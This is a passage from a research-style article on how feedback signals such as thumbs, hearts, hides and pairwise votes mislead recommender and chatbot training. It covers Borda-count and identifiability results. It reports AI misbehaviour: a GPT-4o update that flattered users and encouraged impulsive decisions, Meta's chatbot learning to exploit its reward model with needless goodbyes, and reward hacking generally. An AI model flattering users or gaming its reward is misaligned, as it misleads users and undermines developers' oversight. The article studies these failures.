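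People also leave because they are tired of waiting. Chen and colleagues used days when a provider's servers were busy to separate the effect of a slow answer from that of a difficult question. On compar:IA, a French government website for comparing chatbots, each doubling of the wait lowered the chance of a second question by about 1.3 percentage points, from an average of 23 percent. Most of the loss came from the slowest fifth of conversations. On WildChat, slow replies also discouraged people from continuing. A developer who treats every departure as a judgment of the answer will therefore misread some that were caused by busy servers.

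### The same words can win or lose a vote

Developers can avoid some of these problems by showing people two answers and asking which is better. Visitors to compar:IA, for example, type a question, receive answers from two unnamed models and can vote for one or declare a tie. Ann's general generosity applies to both answers and cancels out, as it does with two results in the same search, but anything that affects only one answer remains.

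In March 2026, compar:IA began storing answers to save money. If a model had already answered the same opening question, the website chose at random between a new answer and a stored one. Visitors saw a new answer appear as the model wrote it, typically over about four seconds. Stored answers were supposed to appear gradually too, but a fault made most of them appear almost at once, so the website was accidentally running an experiment on how answers are presented.

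Chen and colleagues found 474 votes, excluding ties, between a stored answer and a new one. The stored answer won only 22 percent of them, compared with the half expected if the answers were evenly matched. The stored and new answers were similar in length. In comparisons of answers to the same question, appearing immediately still lowered an answer's chance of winning by about 26 percentage points.

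To rule out differences in wording, the researchers looked at 265 texts that had received decisive votes in both forms. The same texts won 57 percent of their votes when they appeared gradually and 29 percent when they appeared all at once. The two figures come from separate votes against other answers, so they don't add up to 100. The website hadn't randomly assigned the two forms in this set of votes, so the comparison is weaker evidence on its own. Together with the random draw, it leaves little doubt that presentation caused the difference.

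Answers that appeared all at once also received 62 percent fewer thumbs up and 86 percent more thumbs down than new answers from the same model to the same question. The effect was smaller but didn't disappear when both answers appeared all at once, so the dullness of a finished answer beside one still being written can't fully explain it.

Voters could also choose a reason for their vote, but presentation wasn't one of the options. Even when the words were identical, they were more likely to call an answer superficial or incorrect, and less likely to call it complete, if it appeared at once. People may sincerely believe they are judging the content when something else has influenced them.

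Chen and colleagues could not tell why it happened. An answer that unfolds may look as if more work went into it, or may just be easier to read. Extra time alone doesn't seem to impress people, because among answers that unfolded, the slower ones were no more likely to win. The size of the effect might also be different on other sites, with more demanding questions and different users. On compar:IA, many of the repeated questions were short, ten of them accounted for 62 percent of the answers the website could have replayed, and schools use the site heavily.

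A developer can deal with this bias by showing every answer at the same pace, or by recording how each one appeared and correcting for it. The correction is possible because the same text turns up under both conditions, which is also why search engines can correct for position. A thumbs up given as a goodbye is harder to correct because the log doesn't record which presses were goodbyes.

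## What does a model learn when it pools feedback with different meanings?

A single model trained on everybody's thumbs, hearts or hides is usually a pooled model, one that assumes all users share the same communication style. The resulting errors are hard to measure in a real log because nobody recorded what each press meant. In an invented example, we can specify what each user likes and how they use the button, then count the errors.

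Suppose a platform has 1,000 users, each of whom sees 100 posts and likes half of them. The 900 ordinary users hide 2 percent of the posts they like and 10 percent of those they dislike. The other 100 are superhiders, like the ones Facebook found, and hide 90 percent of posts whether they like them or not.

| Users | Hides of liked posts | Hides of disliked posts | Share of hides that signal dislike |
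|---|---|---|---|
| 900 ordinary users | 900 | 4,500 | 83% |
| 100 superhiders | 4,500 | 4,500 | 50% |
| Everyone | 5,400 | 9,000 | 62.5% |

A pooled model learns that a hidden post was unwelcome 62.5 percent of the time. That figure is too low for ordinary users and too high for superhiders, whose hides carry no information. If a company asked users about a random sample of hidden posts, it would also get 62.5 percent, so the check would appear to confirm the model. Superhiders are 10 percent of users but supply 9,000 of the 14,400 hides, a share that is also 62.5 percent by coincidence.

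### How a disliked post can outrank a liked one

Everyone on this platform likes post A and dislikes post B. The platform shows post A to 50 ordinary users, who together hide it once on average, and to 50 superhiders, who together hide it 45 times. It shows post B to 100 ordinary users, who together hide it 10 times. Post A therefore gets 46 hides from 100 viewers and post B gets 10 from 100, so a model that ranks posts with fewer hides higher puts post B above post A.

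The ranking would be correct if the two audiences were alike. If each had 90 ordinary users and 10 superhiders, post A would get about 11 hides and post B about 18. The superhiders would add nine hides to each post, so they wouldn't affect the ranking.

However, a less extreme audience can also reverse the order. If no superhiders see post B, post A will collect more hides once 10 of its 100 viewers are superhiders, which is their share of the population. Recommenders create differences between audiences by design. If superhiders happen to be keen gardeners, the platform will show them gardening posts, which they will hide, and it will then demote those posts for ordinary users who would have enjoyed them.

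### Why more data doesn't cure this

If the platform shows each post to 10,000 people in the same proportions, it can expect 4,600 hides for post A and 1,000 for post B. The hide rates of 46 and 10 percent were already right, but the model mistakenly treated a higher rate as a sign of dislike. A larger sample reduces only random error, so it makes the model more confident without correcting that mistake.

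Showing posts to random audiences would help, much as moving results up and down the page helps a search engine. Every post would then get a similar share of superhiders. But the platform still couldn't tell whether a particular superhider liked post A.

Recording who pressed the button would also help, because the platform could then see that 100 users hide 90 percent of the posts they see. But those users might dislike nearly all of those posts, or they might hide posts whether or not they dislike them. This is a problem of identifiability, which is whether even unlimited data could single out one explanation.

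### Two explanations for one record

Suppose Ann presses a "down" arrow on 80 percent of cooking videos and 10 percent of football clips. The obvious explanation is that she dislikes most cooking videos, but she may have mistaken the arrow for a download button and be pressing it on videos she likes. In that case, she likes most of the cooking videos and few of the football clips.

Both explanations fit her record perfectly. In the notation used earlier, r is Ann's satisfaction, from −1 to 1, and y is her action. Reversing her tastes and her communication style together leaves the predicted record unchanged:

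$$\sum_r P(y \mid r, x)\,P(r \mid a, x) = \sum_r P(y \mid -r, x)\,P(-r \mid a, x)$$

The right-hand side has the same terms as the left in the opposite order. The two explanations also give the same prediction for every future press, so a developer can't choose between them by testing them on new data. But they lead to opposite recommendations, since one implies that Ann should see fewer cooking videos and the other implies more.

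Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved a more general result about working out what people want from what they do. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns those wants into behaviour. The planner includes the person's biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, π, where

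$$p(R) = \pi$$

A communication style plays roughly the same role in feedback as the planner does in Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. They show that even if an observer knows how a person would behave in every possible situation, any reward function fits that behaviour, because some planner would ignore the reward and produce the behaviour anyway. Superhiders come close to having such a planner, so their hides are compatible with almost any taste.

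Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't help with Ann. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward, and turning one explanation into its mirror image takes only two minus signs, one for each. Some absurd explanations are also very simple, such as that a person wants nothing at all, or that whatever they do is exactly what they wanted. They conjecture that any sensible account is more complicated than these, since it has to specify how strong each human bias is. They support this conjecture with arguments but don't prove it, and the mirror-image result doesn't depend on it.

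They illustrate the problem with a poker player, also called Alice, who has a strong hand and calls Bob's bet. She may want to win his money and believe she will because her cards are good. Or she may want to flatter him by losing, and believe he will win because he seems confident. We could watch what she does when she knows his cards, but we would still have to assume something about how she reasons to interpret what we saw.

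People nevertheless guess each other's wishes all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions not learned from observation alone. They call these assumptions normative because they concern what counts as a likely desire or a roughly rational choice.

### Which assumptions break the tie?

To interpret Ann's clicks, it would be enough to assume that people press "down" more readily on things they dislike, which rules out the download explanation. This assumption is reasonable for most people but wrong for anyone who does mistake the button for "download".

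This assumption reveals the order of Ann's preferences but not their strength. Let d be the chance that she presses "down" on something she dislikes, k the chance that she presses it on something she likes, and q(a) the chance that she dislikes an item of type a. Ignoring indifference,

$$P(\text{down} \mid a) = k + (d - k)\,q(a)$$

If d is greater than k, a higher press rate means that she dislikes a larger share of the items of that type, so she prefers football to cooking. But the press rates don't determine how large each share is. She may dislike 80 percent of the cooking videos and 10 percent of the football clips, and press "down" on exactly those. Or she may dislike every cooking video and no football clip, and press "down" on 80 percent of what she dislikes and 10 percent of what she likes.

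The platform needs outside evidence to choose between these, such as Ann's own ratings of a few videos, or another action whose meaning it is willing to assume. Milli, Belli and Hardt made that kind of assumption about Twitter's "See less often". Other assumptions can help make individual styles learnable, such as assuming that a user's style stays the same for all content.

### What does a model learn from mixed votes?

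Chatbot developers often ask people to choose between two answers, and researchers have worked out in more detail what a model learns from pooling such choices. The central result, from *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023), concerns hidden context, which is anything that affects people's feedback but is missing from the model's input. Examples include who is choosing, their mood and the instructions they received. A user's communication style is also hidden context if the model doesn't know who the user is.

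The standard method, based on the Bradley–Terry model, gives each answer one score for everyone, rather than one per user. It converts the difference between two answers' scores into the probability that a person prefers one to the other, using the same formula as Bayesian Personalized Ranking. The trained scores reflect people's preferences if everyone shares the same ones, apart from some random error. But when people choose differently for reasons hidden from the model, it still has to fit all their choices with one set of scores.

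Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the scores then rank answers by their Borda count, a quantity from voting theory. An answer's Borda count is the average probability that people prefer it to each of the n possible answers:

$$BC(a) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_b P(a \text{ beats } b)$$

The sum includes a comparison of the answer with itself, which counts as one half. An answer that nearly always wins has a high Borda count. The theorem assumes unlimited comparisons of pairs drawn at random and a model flexible enough to give each answer any score.

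In the basic version of the method, training stops adjusting an answer's score once the answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual win rate. An answer that wins more often therefore needs a higher score.

### Student aid and the Borda count

Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot that helps American school students apply to college. Its developer asks users whether they want to see information about the Pell Grant, which is aid for students from low-income families. If 80 percent of users come from high-income families, most will prefer other content. The chatbot then learns to mention the grant less often, which is slightly better for most students and much worse for those who need the money.

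The harm depends on how much each student cares. Suppose grant information benefits a low-income student by 20 points and inconveniences a high-income student by 1 point. The average benefit of showing it is 0.2 × 20 − 0.8 × 1, or 3.2 points. But the information wins only 20 percent of comparisons with other content, so its Borda count is (0.5 + 0.2)/2 = 0.35, against 0.65 for the other content. The ranking would be the same if the benefit to a low-income student were 2,000 points, because each student still casts one vote.

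These students all mean the same thing by their votes and differ only in what they need. A difference in meaning would affect the model in the same way. If every student benefited equally from grant information but 80 percent thought the developer was asking which content to leave out, the votes would again be 80 to 20 against it.

The Borda count can also overrule a majority. In another example from Siththaranjan and colleagues, three groups of users value three options differently.

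| Option | Value to 60% of users | Value to 30% | Value to 10% | Average value | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
| 2 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

Option 1 has the highest average value and beats each of the others by 60 percent to 40. But option 2 beats option 3 by 90 percent to 10, and that margin gives it the highest Borda count. If the developer had left out option 3, option 1 would have come first.

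Users who understand this have a reason to vote insincerely. If a quarter of the largest group claimed to prefer option 3 to option 2, the Borda count of option 2 would fall to 0.55 and the group's favourite would win. Their votes for option 3 would no longer mean they preferred it. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists strategic voting and the neglect of rare but important preferences among the weaknesses that training on human comparisons inherits from the Borda count.

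### When pooling is harmless

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that, under mild conditions, the scores still rank answers by average value if the hidden context affects every answer in the same random way. For example, if everyone agrees which answer is better but 30 percent of votes are mistakes, the better answer still gets 70 percent of the votes. The ranking can go wrong when people's habits affect some answers more than others, as when they give a thumbs up to whichever answer ends the conversation.

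The Borda result also has limits. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a 2025 finding by Xiao and colleagues that this kind of training does follow the majority if only one person judges each pair of answers. The result also doesn't cover hearts and hides, because they are not comparisons. A model that predicts them from the item alone learns how often people press each button, as in the example of posts A and B.

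No method of scoring answers from votes alone can recover their average value in every case. Siththaranjan and colleagues show this with two imaginary populations choosing between answers a and b. In one, b is worth 3 points more than a to half the people and 1 point less to the rest, so b is better on average. In the other, b is worth 1 point more to half and 3 points less to the rest, so a is better. Both populations split their votes evenly, so no method that uses only the votes can tell them apart. *What Does Preference Learning Recover from Pairwise Comparison Data?* (2026) makes a similar point by treating the probability of preferring one answer to another as the basic information that comparisons contain.

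### Giving each answer a range of scores

Siththaranjan and colleagues propose a partial remedy called distributional preference learning. Instead of a single score, the model gives each answer a range of possible scores, intended to represent how its value varies with the hidden context. One version estimates a mean μ(a) and a standard deviation σ(a), and predicts that a beats b with probability

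$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(a) - \mu(b)}{\sqrt{\sigma(a)^2 + \sigma(b)^2}}\right)$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If a's mean score is 1 point higher than b's, a should win 92 percent of the time when both standard deviations are 0.5, but only 64 percent when both are 2. An answer that wins about half its comparisons against good and bad rivals alike probably divides people, so the model gives it a wide spread. This spread represents disagreement, so it needn't shrink as more data comes in. Another version estimates how likely each of ten evenly spaced scores is.

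A measure called r² summarises the result for a whole dataset:

$$r^2 = \frac{\text{variance of the mean scores}}{\text{variance of the mean scores} + \text{average variance within answers}}$$

A value near 1 means the answers themselves explain most of the variation in scores, while a low value suggests that hidden context matters a lot.

The researchers first tried the method on artificial data, where each option was a number between 0 and 1. Each option below 0.8 had the same value to every user. Options of 0.8 or more were worth twice their number to half the users and nothing to the rest. An ordinary model's scores closely followed the Borda count, while the new method correctly gave a wide spread of scores to the options that users valued differently.

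The researchers then used a dataset in which Anthropic had asked people to choose the more helpful chatbot answer in some comparisons and the less harmful one in others. Once a developer combines the two sets of comparisons, the question each person was answering becomes hidden context.

At first the models could infer the question from the prompt, because the comparisons about harm mostly used prompts designed to provoke bad behaviour. To prevent this, the researchers had GPT-3.5 relabel a random half of the data using the opposite question. The test therefore shows that the method can detect a strong hidden context, but not how common such contexts are in ordinary data.

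| Training data | r², mean-and-deviation version | r², ten-score version |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness only | 0.89 | 0.63 |
| Harmlessness only | 0.77 | 0.53 |
| Both | 0.53 | 0.41 |

In both versions, r² was lowest for the mixed data, as expected. But an r² of 0.53 came from mixed data in one version and unmixed data in the other, so the value means little without a comparison. A company with one large log of thumbs ratings may have no unmixed data to compare it with.

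Siththaranjan and colleagues also tested the models on 187 pairs of answers to jailbreaks, prompts that try to trick a chatbot into doing something harmful. Each pair had one safe answer and one harmful one. An ordinary model trained on the combined data preferred the harmful answer 25 percent of the time. The ten-score version preferred it 32 percent of the time when the researchers ranked answers by their mean score, but only 13 percent when they ranked answers by the bottom 1 percent of their score range. With the second ranking method, it was still nearly as good as the ordinary model at judging helpfulness (66 percent accuracy against 68).

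This kind of caution makes sense when disagreement is a sign of danger, but it would be a poor way to rank post A. Everyone liked the post, but superhiders usually hid it while ordinary users rarely did. Reactions to it would therefore look divided, and a cautious ranking could push it down even further.

### What does disagreement reveal?

Distributional preference learning can detect disagreement, but it can't distinguish differences in taste from differences in what people mean by a vote. In the combined data, choosing an answer sometimes meant "this is more helpful" and sometimes "this is less harmful". If everyone had answered the same question, but some cared mostly about helpfulness and others about harm, they could have made exactly the same choices, and the model would have produced the same spread. The right response is different in each case, because people with different tastes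 may need different answers, while people who mean different things by a vote may want the same one.

Disagreement may also have nothing to do with either. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, consider an even split between two answers and describe three populations that would produce it:

- Everyone has a slight, changeable leaning, and each vote is as good as random.
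- Half the people always prefer one answer and half always prefer the other.
- Nobody has a preference, but the form makes them choose.

Anonymous votes can't distinguish these populations, however many there are. Letting people abstain reveals how many have no preference. Asking the same person twice separates lasting disagreement from random variation. If D is the probability that two votes differ, and τ is the amount of lasting disagreement, Saravanan and colleagues show that

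$$D_{\text{different people}} - D_{\text{same person}} = \frac{\tau}{2}$$

For example, if two people disagree half the time but each person contradicts themselves only 10 percent of the time, τ is 0.8. τ would be 1 if nobody ever contradicted themselves, and 0 if everyone voted at random.

Saravanan and colleagues tested this only on simulated data and assumed that a person's second vote doesn't depend on remembering the first. Real people may repeat their first vote to be consistent, which would make their disagreements look more permanent than they are.

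Even a perfect measurement of τ wouldn't show what the lasting disagreement was about. Saravanan and colleagues note that people may have different values, use different criteria, or understand the task differently. For example, if the platform shows Ann a cooking video twice, she will press what she thinks is the download button both times.

### Does it help to offer three answers?

*Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity* (Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis, 2025) studies how to discover the mix of tastes in a population when each user makes only one choice. It assumes that a user's satisfaction is a weighted sum of an answer's features, such as its length and style, and that the weights differ between users. If half the users have one set of weights and the other half have exactly the opposite, votes between any two answers split evenly, just as they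 would if no one cared about any of the features.

Asking users to choose among three answers can distinguish these populations. Suppose the answers are short, medium and long, and half the users strongly prefer long answers and the other half short ones. With plausible numbers, 44 percent of users choose the short answer, 44 percent the long one and 12 percent the medium one. If nobody cares about length, each answer gets a third of the votes. Chidambaram and colleagues show that, under their assumptions and with enough variety in the answers, three-way choices are enough to recover the whole mixture of weights.

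But the weights describe how people vote, which may not match what they want. Suppose everyone prefers long answers, but half the users think they are supposed to pick the answer that most needs changing. Those users will mostly pick the short one, and the totals could again be 44, 12 and 44 percent. The developer would correctly find two groups who vote in opposite ways, but would then train a model to give short answers to people who want long ones.

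### How much does pooling cost?

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) calculated how much pooling feedback can lower average satisfaction when users' tastes differ. They describe standard training as fitting a "mythical user" to everybody's choices. Their measure, distortion, is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average satisfaction to the average satisfaction the trained model achieves.

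The loss depends on β, which represents how reliably people choose the answer they prefer. With satisfaction running from 0 to 1 and β at 5, someone choosing between the best and worst possible answers picks the best 99.3 percent of the time. If each user makes only one comparison, Gölz and colleagues prove that the distortion of any method is at least

$$\frac{\beta}{2} \cdot \frac{1 + e^{-\beta}}{1 - e^{-\beta}}$$

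which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Whatever method a developer uses, there are populations for which it achieves only about 40 percent of the possible average satisfaction, even with an unlimited number of users.

Developers usually limit how far training can move a chatbot from its original behaviour. Under that limit, the distortion of standard training can grow exponentially with β, while the distortion of an alternative called Nash learning stays near the minimum of β/2. Nash learning looks for a mixture of answers that no other permitted mixture would beat in a vote. Both distortion results are worst cases, so they don't predict the loss in an ordinary population.

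Pooling also gives some people's preferences more weight than others'. *The Sign Estimator* (2025) shows that, in one standard mathematical setting, a user who chooses an answer with probability p has a weight proportional to p(1 − p). This product is 0.25 for someone who chooses each of two answers half the time and 0.0475 for someone who chooses the same one 95 percent of the time, so the undecided person counts about five times as much. This inequality arises even if everyone votes equally often, whereas superhiders had too much influence because they pressed so often.

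The ranking can also depend on which answers the developer compared, and more data would not remove this dependence. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show that direct preference optimization, which trains a chatbot on comparisons without a separate reward model, also ranks answers by Borda count. They estimated political groups' preferences from 1,519 Pew Research Center survey questions, then varied how often each option appeared in comparisons. The Borda ranking changed for 306 questions, or 20 percent, and the top option changed for 136.

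Sometimes the effect is tiny. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, one type of user loves long summaries, another loves short ones, and a third slightly prefers medium ones. Long and short summaries each give more satisfaction on average, but medium ones have the highest Borda count. By their figures, medium summaries win only 50.3 percent of comparisons with either alternative, so a chatbot trained on these votes would barely favour them.

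Shirali and colleagues also trained reward models on real chatbot conversations, with simulated users who preferred long, short or medium-length text. A pooled model agreed with the users' average preference on 89.6 percent of test pairs. A model trained only on choices that all three types agreed on reached 93.9 percent. Pooling lowered agreement by about four percentage points in this test, far less than in the worst cases. But the simulated users all voted for what they wanted, so the test measured only the harm from mixing tastes, not from misreading votes.

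## What happened when chatbots were trained on user reactions?

Between 2023 and 2026, several companies and research teams trained chatbots on people's reactions or used predicted reactions to choose answers. Users often liked the results, but the chatbots also developed unintended habits, such as ending conversations early, flattering people or avoiding difficult work.

Such habits can have at least three causes. Users may mean different things by the same reaction, with some giving it as praise and others as a goodbye. They may share a bias, such as a weakness for compliments, that skews their reactions in the same direction. Or the developer may optimise too hard, so that the chatbot learns to exploit the reward model's mistakes, as happened with version 12 of Meta's AI characters. Gentler training helps with over-optimisation, but it doesn't change what users meant by their reactions.

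### Does a reply mean that the last message was good?

Pang, Roller and colleagues (2023), in *Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue*, tested several user reactions as signs of a good message from the same chatbot. They took 3.1 million messages written by BlenderBot, a research chatbot that Meta had opened to the public, and labelled each one good or bad according to what the user did next. For each definition of "good", they trained a model to predict the label. BlenderBot then wrote 20 possible replies to each user message, and the model picked the one it scored highest.

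Crowdworkers compared the chosen replies with BlenderBot's usual ones. The lead in this table is the percentage of comparisons that the chosen replies won minus the percentage they lost. A language model judged which replies were controversial or unfriendly.

| What counted as a good message | Lead over usual replies | Controversial | Unfriendly |
|---|---|---|---|
| (Usual replies) | – | 17.0% | 9.0% |
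| The user replied | −1.0 | 24.5% | 12.5% |
| The user replied with at least 20 words | +12.0 | 17.0% | 12.5% |
| The user replied joyfully, with at least five words | +9.5 | 8.5% | 6.0% |

Selecting chatbot messages to get any reply produced the most controversial messages, and crowdworkers liked them no better than the chatbot's usual ones. Pang and colleagues suggest these messages may have provoked people into answering. Selecting for joyful replies halved the share of controversial messages, but they warn that this could also discourage serious conversations about injustice or a bad day.

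The percentages look like counts out of 200. If so, the fall from 17 to 8.5 percent is probably real, while the rise in unfriendly messages from 9 to 12.5 percent could easily be due to chance.

The most likely problem is that a user's reply can signal either interest or annoyance. The results can't show whether some users often argue or all users occasionally do. Over-optimisation is less likely, because BlenderBot never changed and the model only chose among 20 replies that BlenderBot might have given anyway.

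### How Meta's chatbot learned to say goodbye

Han and colleagues went further in their experiment with hearts on Meta's chatbot by training the chatbot itself. They made three versions that differed only in the weight given to the predicted chance of a heart during training. The weights were 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety in every version, and 0, 0.1 or 0.3 for hearts.

They then assigned users at random to one of the three versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

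| Result | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in the rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Violations in safety tests | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |

Only about 0.1 percent of answers initially received a heart, so these gains raised hearts from roughly 1,000 per million answers to 1,100 or 1,280. The larger gain is very unlikely to be due to chance. The smaller one is less certain, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about 1 to 19 percent. That interval may be too narrow because it treats every prompt as independent, although one user can send many hearts.

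Han and colleagues reported helpfulness losses of 4 and 16 percent. These percentages are better evidence that helpfulness fell than of how much it fell, because they come from another reward model's scores, which have no natural zero.

The extra goodbyes came from users' habit of ending conversations with a heart. In the training data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as an average message to receive a heart, so the reward model scored farewells highly and the chatbot learned to produce more of them. In one example, a user greeted the chatbot, and it replied that it had been nice chatting and wished them a wonderful day. The version trained with the higher weight on hearts said goodbye turn after turn to a user typing gibberish. Both versions trained on hearts also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the version trained without them.

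The word "bye" can't explain much of the gain in hearts. If an answer containing it is twice as likely as average to receive a heart, raising the share of such answers from 0.72 to 2.8 percent should produce only about 2 percent more hearts. Much of the remaining 26 points may have come from the chatbot's tone, which became noticeably more cheerful. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

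Ending conversations early could also raise the share of answers that receive a heart without pleasing anyone more. If one conversation in 100 ends with a heart and conversations average ten answers, 0.1 percent of answers receive a heart. If the chatbot shortens conversations to an average of eight answers, the rate rises to 0.125 percent, a gain of 25 percent, even though one conversation in 100 still ends with a heart.

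The main problem is again that the same reaction means different things to different users. Goodbyes nearly tripled even at the lower weight, where Han and colleagues saw no obvious reward hacking. Over-optimisation made the problem worse, as only the version with the higher weight said goodbye repeatedly.

The experiment can't show whether a heart meant different things to different users. Everyone may occasionally say goodbye with a heart, in which case the developer could compare closing messages only with other closing messages. Or a minority may always do so, and then it would help to know who they are. Han and colleagues propose another remedy, rewarding predicted hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness. That should allow a goodbye at the end of a conversation but not in reply to "hello".

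### Why developers still want users' reactions

Users know what they wanted from a chatbot, while hired annotators judge its answers by the company's guidelines. An annotator can check whether a cover letter is well organised but can't easily tell whether a message comforted somebody after a breakup. Han and colleagues argue that users' reactions can reveal needs of this kind, and their largest gains came in emotional conversations. But they measured those gains in heart reactions, so the results aren't independent evidence that the chatbot met people's needs better.

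Reactions are also plentiful and cheap to collect, and developers can use them even though each one rates a single answer instead of comparing two. To test this kind of feedback, the researchers took a public set of comparisons, kept one answer from each pair and labelled it good or bad. A reward model trained on these labels was only about 3 percent less accurate at picking the better of two answers than one trained on the original pairs.

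The heart model was also good at predicting how users would react to a new chatbot. Han and colleagues had it score ten earlier versions' answers to the same 10,000 prompts, then compared the average scores with the change in hearts when Meta tested each version on real users. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 0.8 to 0.99, but even 0.8 would help a company reject an unpopular version before releasing it.

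Meta hadn't trained any of those ten versions to attract hearts. In the two versions it did train on hearts, the predictions held up fairly well, though predictions often fail once a chatbot learns to exploit them. The average predicted score rose by 18 and 33 percent, while the real rate of hearts rose by 9.7 and 28 percent.

A correlation of 0.95 shows that the model could predict hearts, but it doesn't show what people meant by them. If users reliably sent hearts with their goodbyes, a model that only recognised goodbyes would also predict hearts well. To find evidence that hearts reflect satisfaction, Han and colleagues checked whether new users were still active in their second week. Users whose rate of hearts on the first day was 10 percentage points higher had 8 percent higher odds of staying. The odds were 5 percent higher for the same difference in thumbs up and 7 percent lower for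 the same difference in thumbs down.

This suggests that hearts are a good sign on average, although people who already like chatbots may both send more hearts and stay longer. It is weak evidence of the value of the 28 percent gain, which amounts to 0.028 percentage points. If the relationship were causal, that gain would raise the odds of staying by about 0.02 percent.

The heart model was also poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone and style. That limit seems sensible, because hearts are reasonable evidence of whether people enjoy a warmer chatbot but weak evidence of whether its answers are true.

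### What went wrong with GPT-4o in April 2025?

OpenAI also rewarded a chatbot for users' reactions in an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered people so heavily that OpenAI withdrew it within days. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes a user who mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea. The model replied that it had potential. More seriously, the model encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

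OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the update added a reward based on thumbs up and thumbs down, along with changes to memory and fresher data. The model did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small group of users who tried it in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy in its release process and sided with the users.

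The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI had seen enough problems to change the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about a day.

Teams at OpenAI concluded that training had given too much weight to exchanges that users liked, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who drew on interviews with current and former employees. OpenAI was more cautious in public. Its early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial may have contributed to the sycophancy, and that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping it in check.

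Changes to a chatbot's training can each pass tests alone but fail when combined. Suppose the main reward takes 1 point off an answer for flattery, and each of three changes adds 0.4 points for it. With one or two of the changes, flattery still lowers the answer's score. With all three, it raises the score by 0.2 points, so training starts to encourage it. If one of the changes is a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, leaving it out would prevent the failure, but so would leaving out either of the others, so it would be wrong to blame only the ratings.

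OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that the last couple of updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version was one of those updates, so the new thumbs reward can't be the only cause of ChatGPT's flattery, though it may have made an existing problem worse.

Users' shared bias towards agreeable answers is the most likely underlying fault. OpenAI observed that user feedback can favour such answers, and Claude's users had given more thumbs up than average to conversations that could mislead them. The balance between the rewards then turned that bias into a noticeable change. OpenAI hasn't published anything suggesting that users disagreed about what a thumbs up or down meant.

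Users may well have disagreed about flattery. Those in the A/B test liked the new version on average, while many of the most vocal users hated it once everyone had it. Perhaps tastes differ, and most people mildly enjoy compliments while a minority can't stand them. Or the same person may enjoy the first compliment and tire of them by the tenth. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, an earlier, shorter statement, supports both possibilities. It cites too much focus on short-term feedback as the cause, and adds that one default personality can't suit the 500 million people then using ChatGPT each week.

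### How a small bias becomes a large one

A slight preference for agreement can have a large effect on a trained chatbot. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, explain this using an idealised form of the usual training method. Let P₀(a) be the chance that the chatbot gives answer a before training, s(a) the reward model's score for that answer, and λ the strength of training. Afterwards, the chance is

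$$P_\lambda(a) = \frac{P_0(a)\,e^{\lambda s(a)}}{Z}$$

where Z is whatever number makes the chances add up to 1.

Suppose a user believes something false, and 20 percent of the chatbot's possible answers agree with them. If every agreeing answer scores 1 point more than every correction, training multiplies the odds of agreement by e^λ. With the same rater bias, the share of agreeing answers rises to 40 percent when λ is 1 and to 83 percent when λ is 3.

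Strong training can also increase agreement when the reward model gives corrections higher scores on average. Suppose all corrections score 1, while nine in ten agreeing answers score 0 and the tenth, which is more charming, scores 3. Agreeing answers then average 0.3. If they make up 20 percent of answers before training, their share falls to 17 percent with λ at 0.5 but rises to 58 percent with λ at 2, because strong training depends mostly on the highest scores.

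These examples suggest a way to identify the cause of an unwanted habit. If the habit appears only under strong training, over-optimisation is a likely cause. If it grows even under gentle training, the feedback itself probably favours it. Meta's goodbyes increased even at the lower weight, so the feedback probably favoured them. OpenAI didn't compare different weights in its two statements, so the same test isn't possible for GPT-4o.

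In experiments, Shapira and colleagues found that reward models often scored agreement above correction, and that the gap predicted which way the chatbot's behaviour would change. They also worked out the smallest penalty on agreement that would stop training from making sycophancy worse. Developers can apply this penalty only if they can recognise when an answer agrees with a false belief, and it would not remove sycophancy that existed before training.

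*From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026) examined how strongly people favor validating answers, using three collections of choices between chatbot answers and accounting for whether the user's claim was valid. The preferred answers were somewhat more validating on average. But ties were common, the size of the difference varied between collections, and the largest differences often occurred where agreement was appropriate.

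People therefore seem to prefer agreement partly because they like being told, correctly, that they are right, and not just because they like flattery. The pressure to agree also varied with how open the user was to other views. However, these users were choosing between two answers, and people who click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button unprompted may behave differently.

### Chatbots that learn whom to mislead

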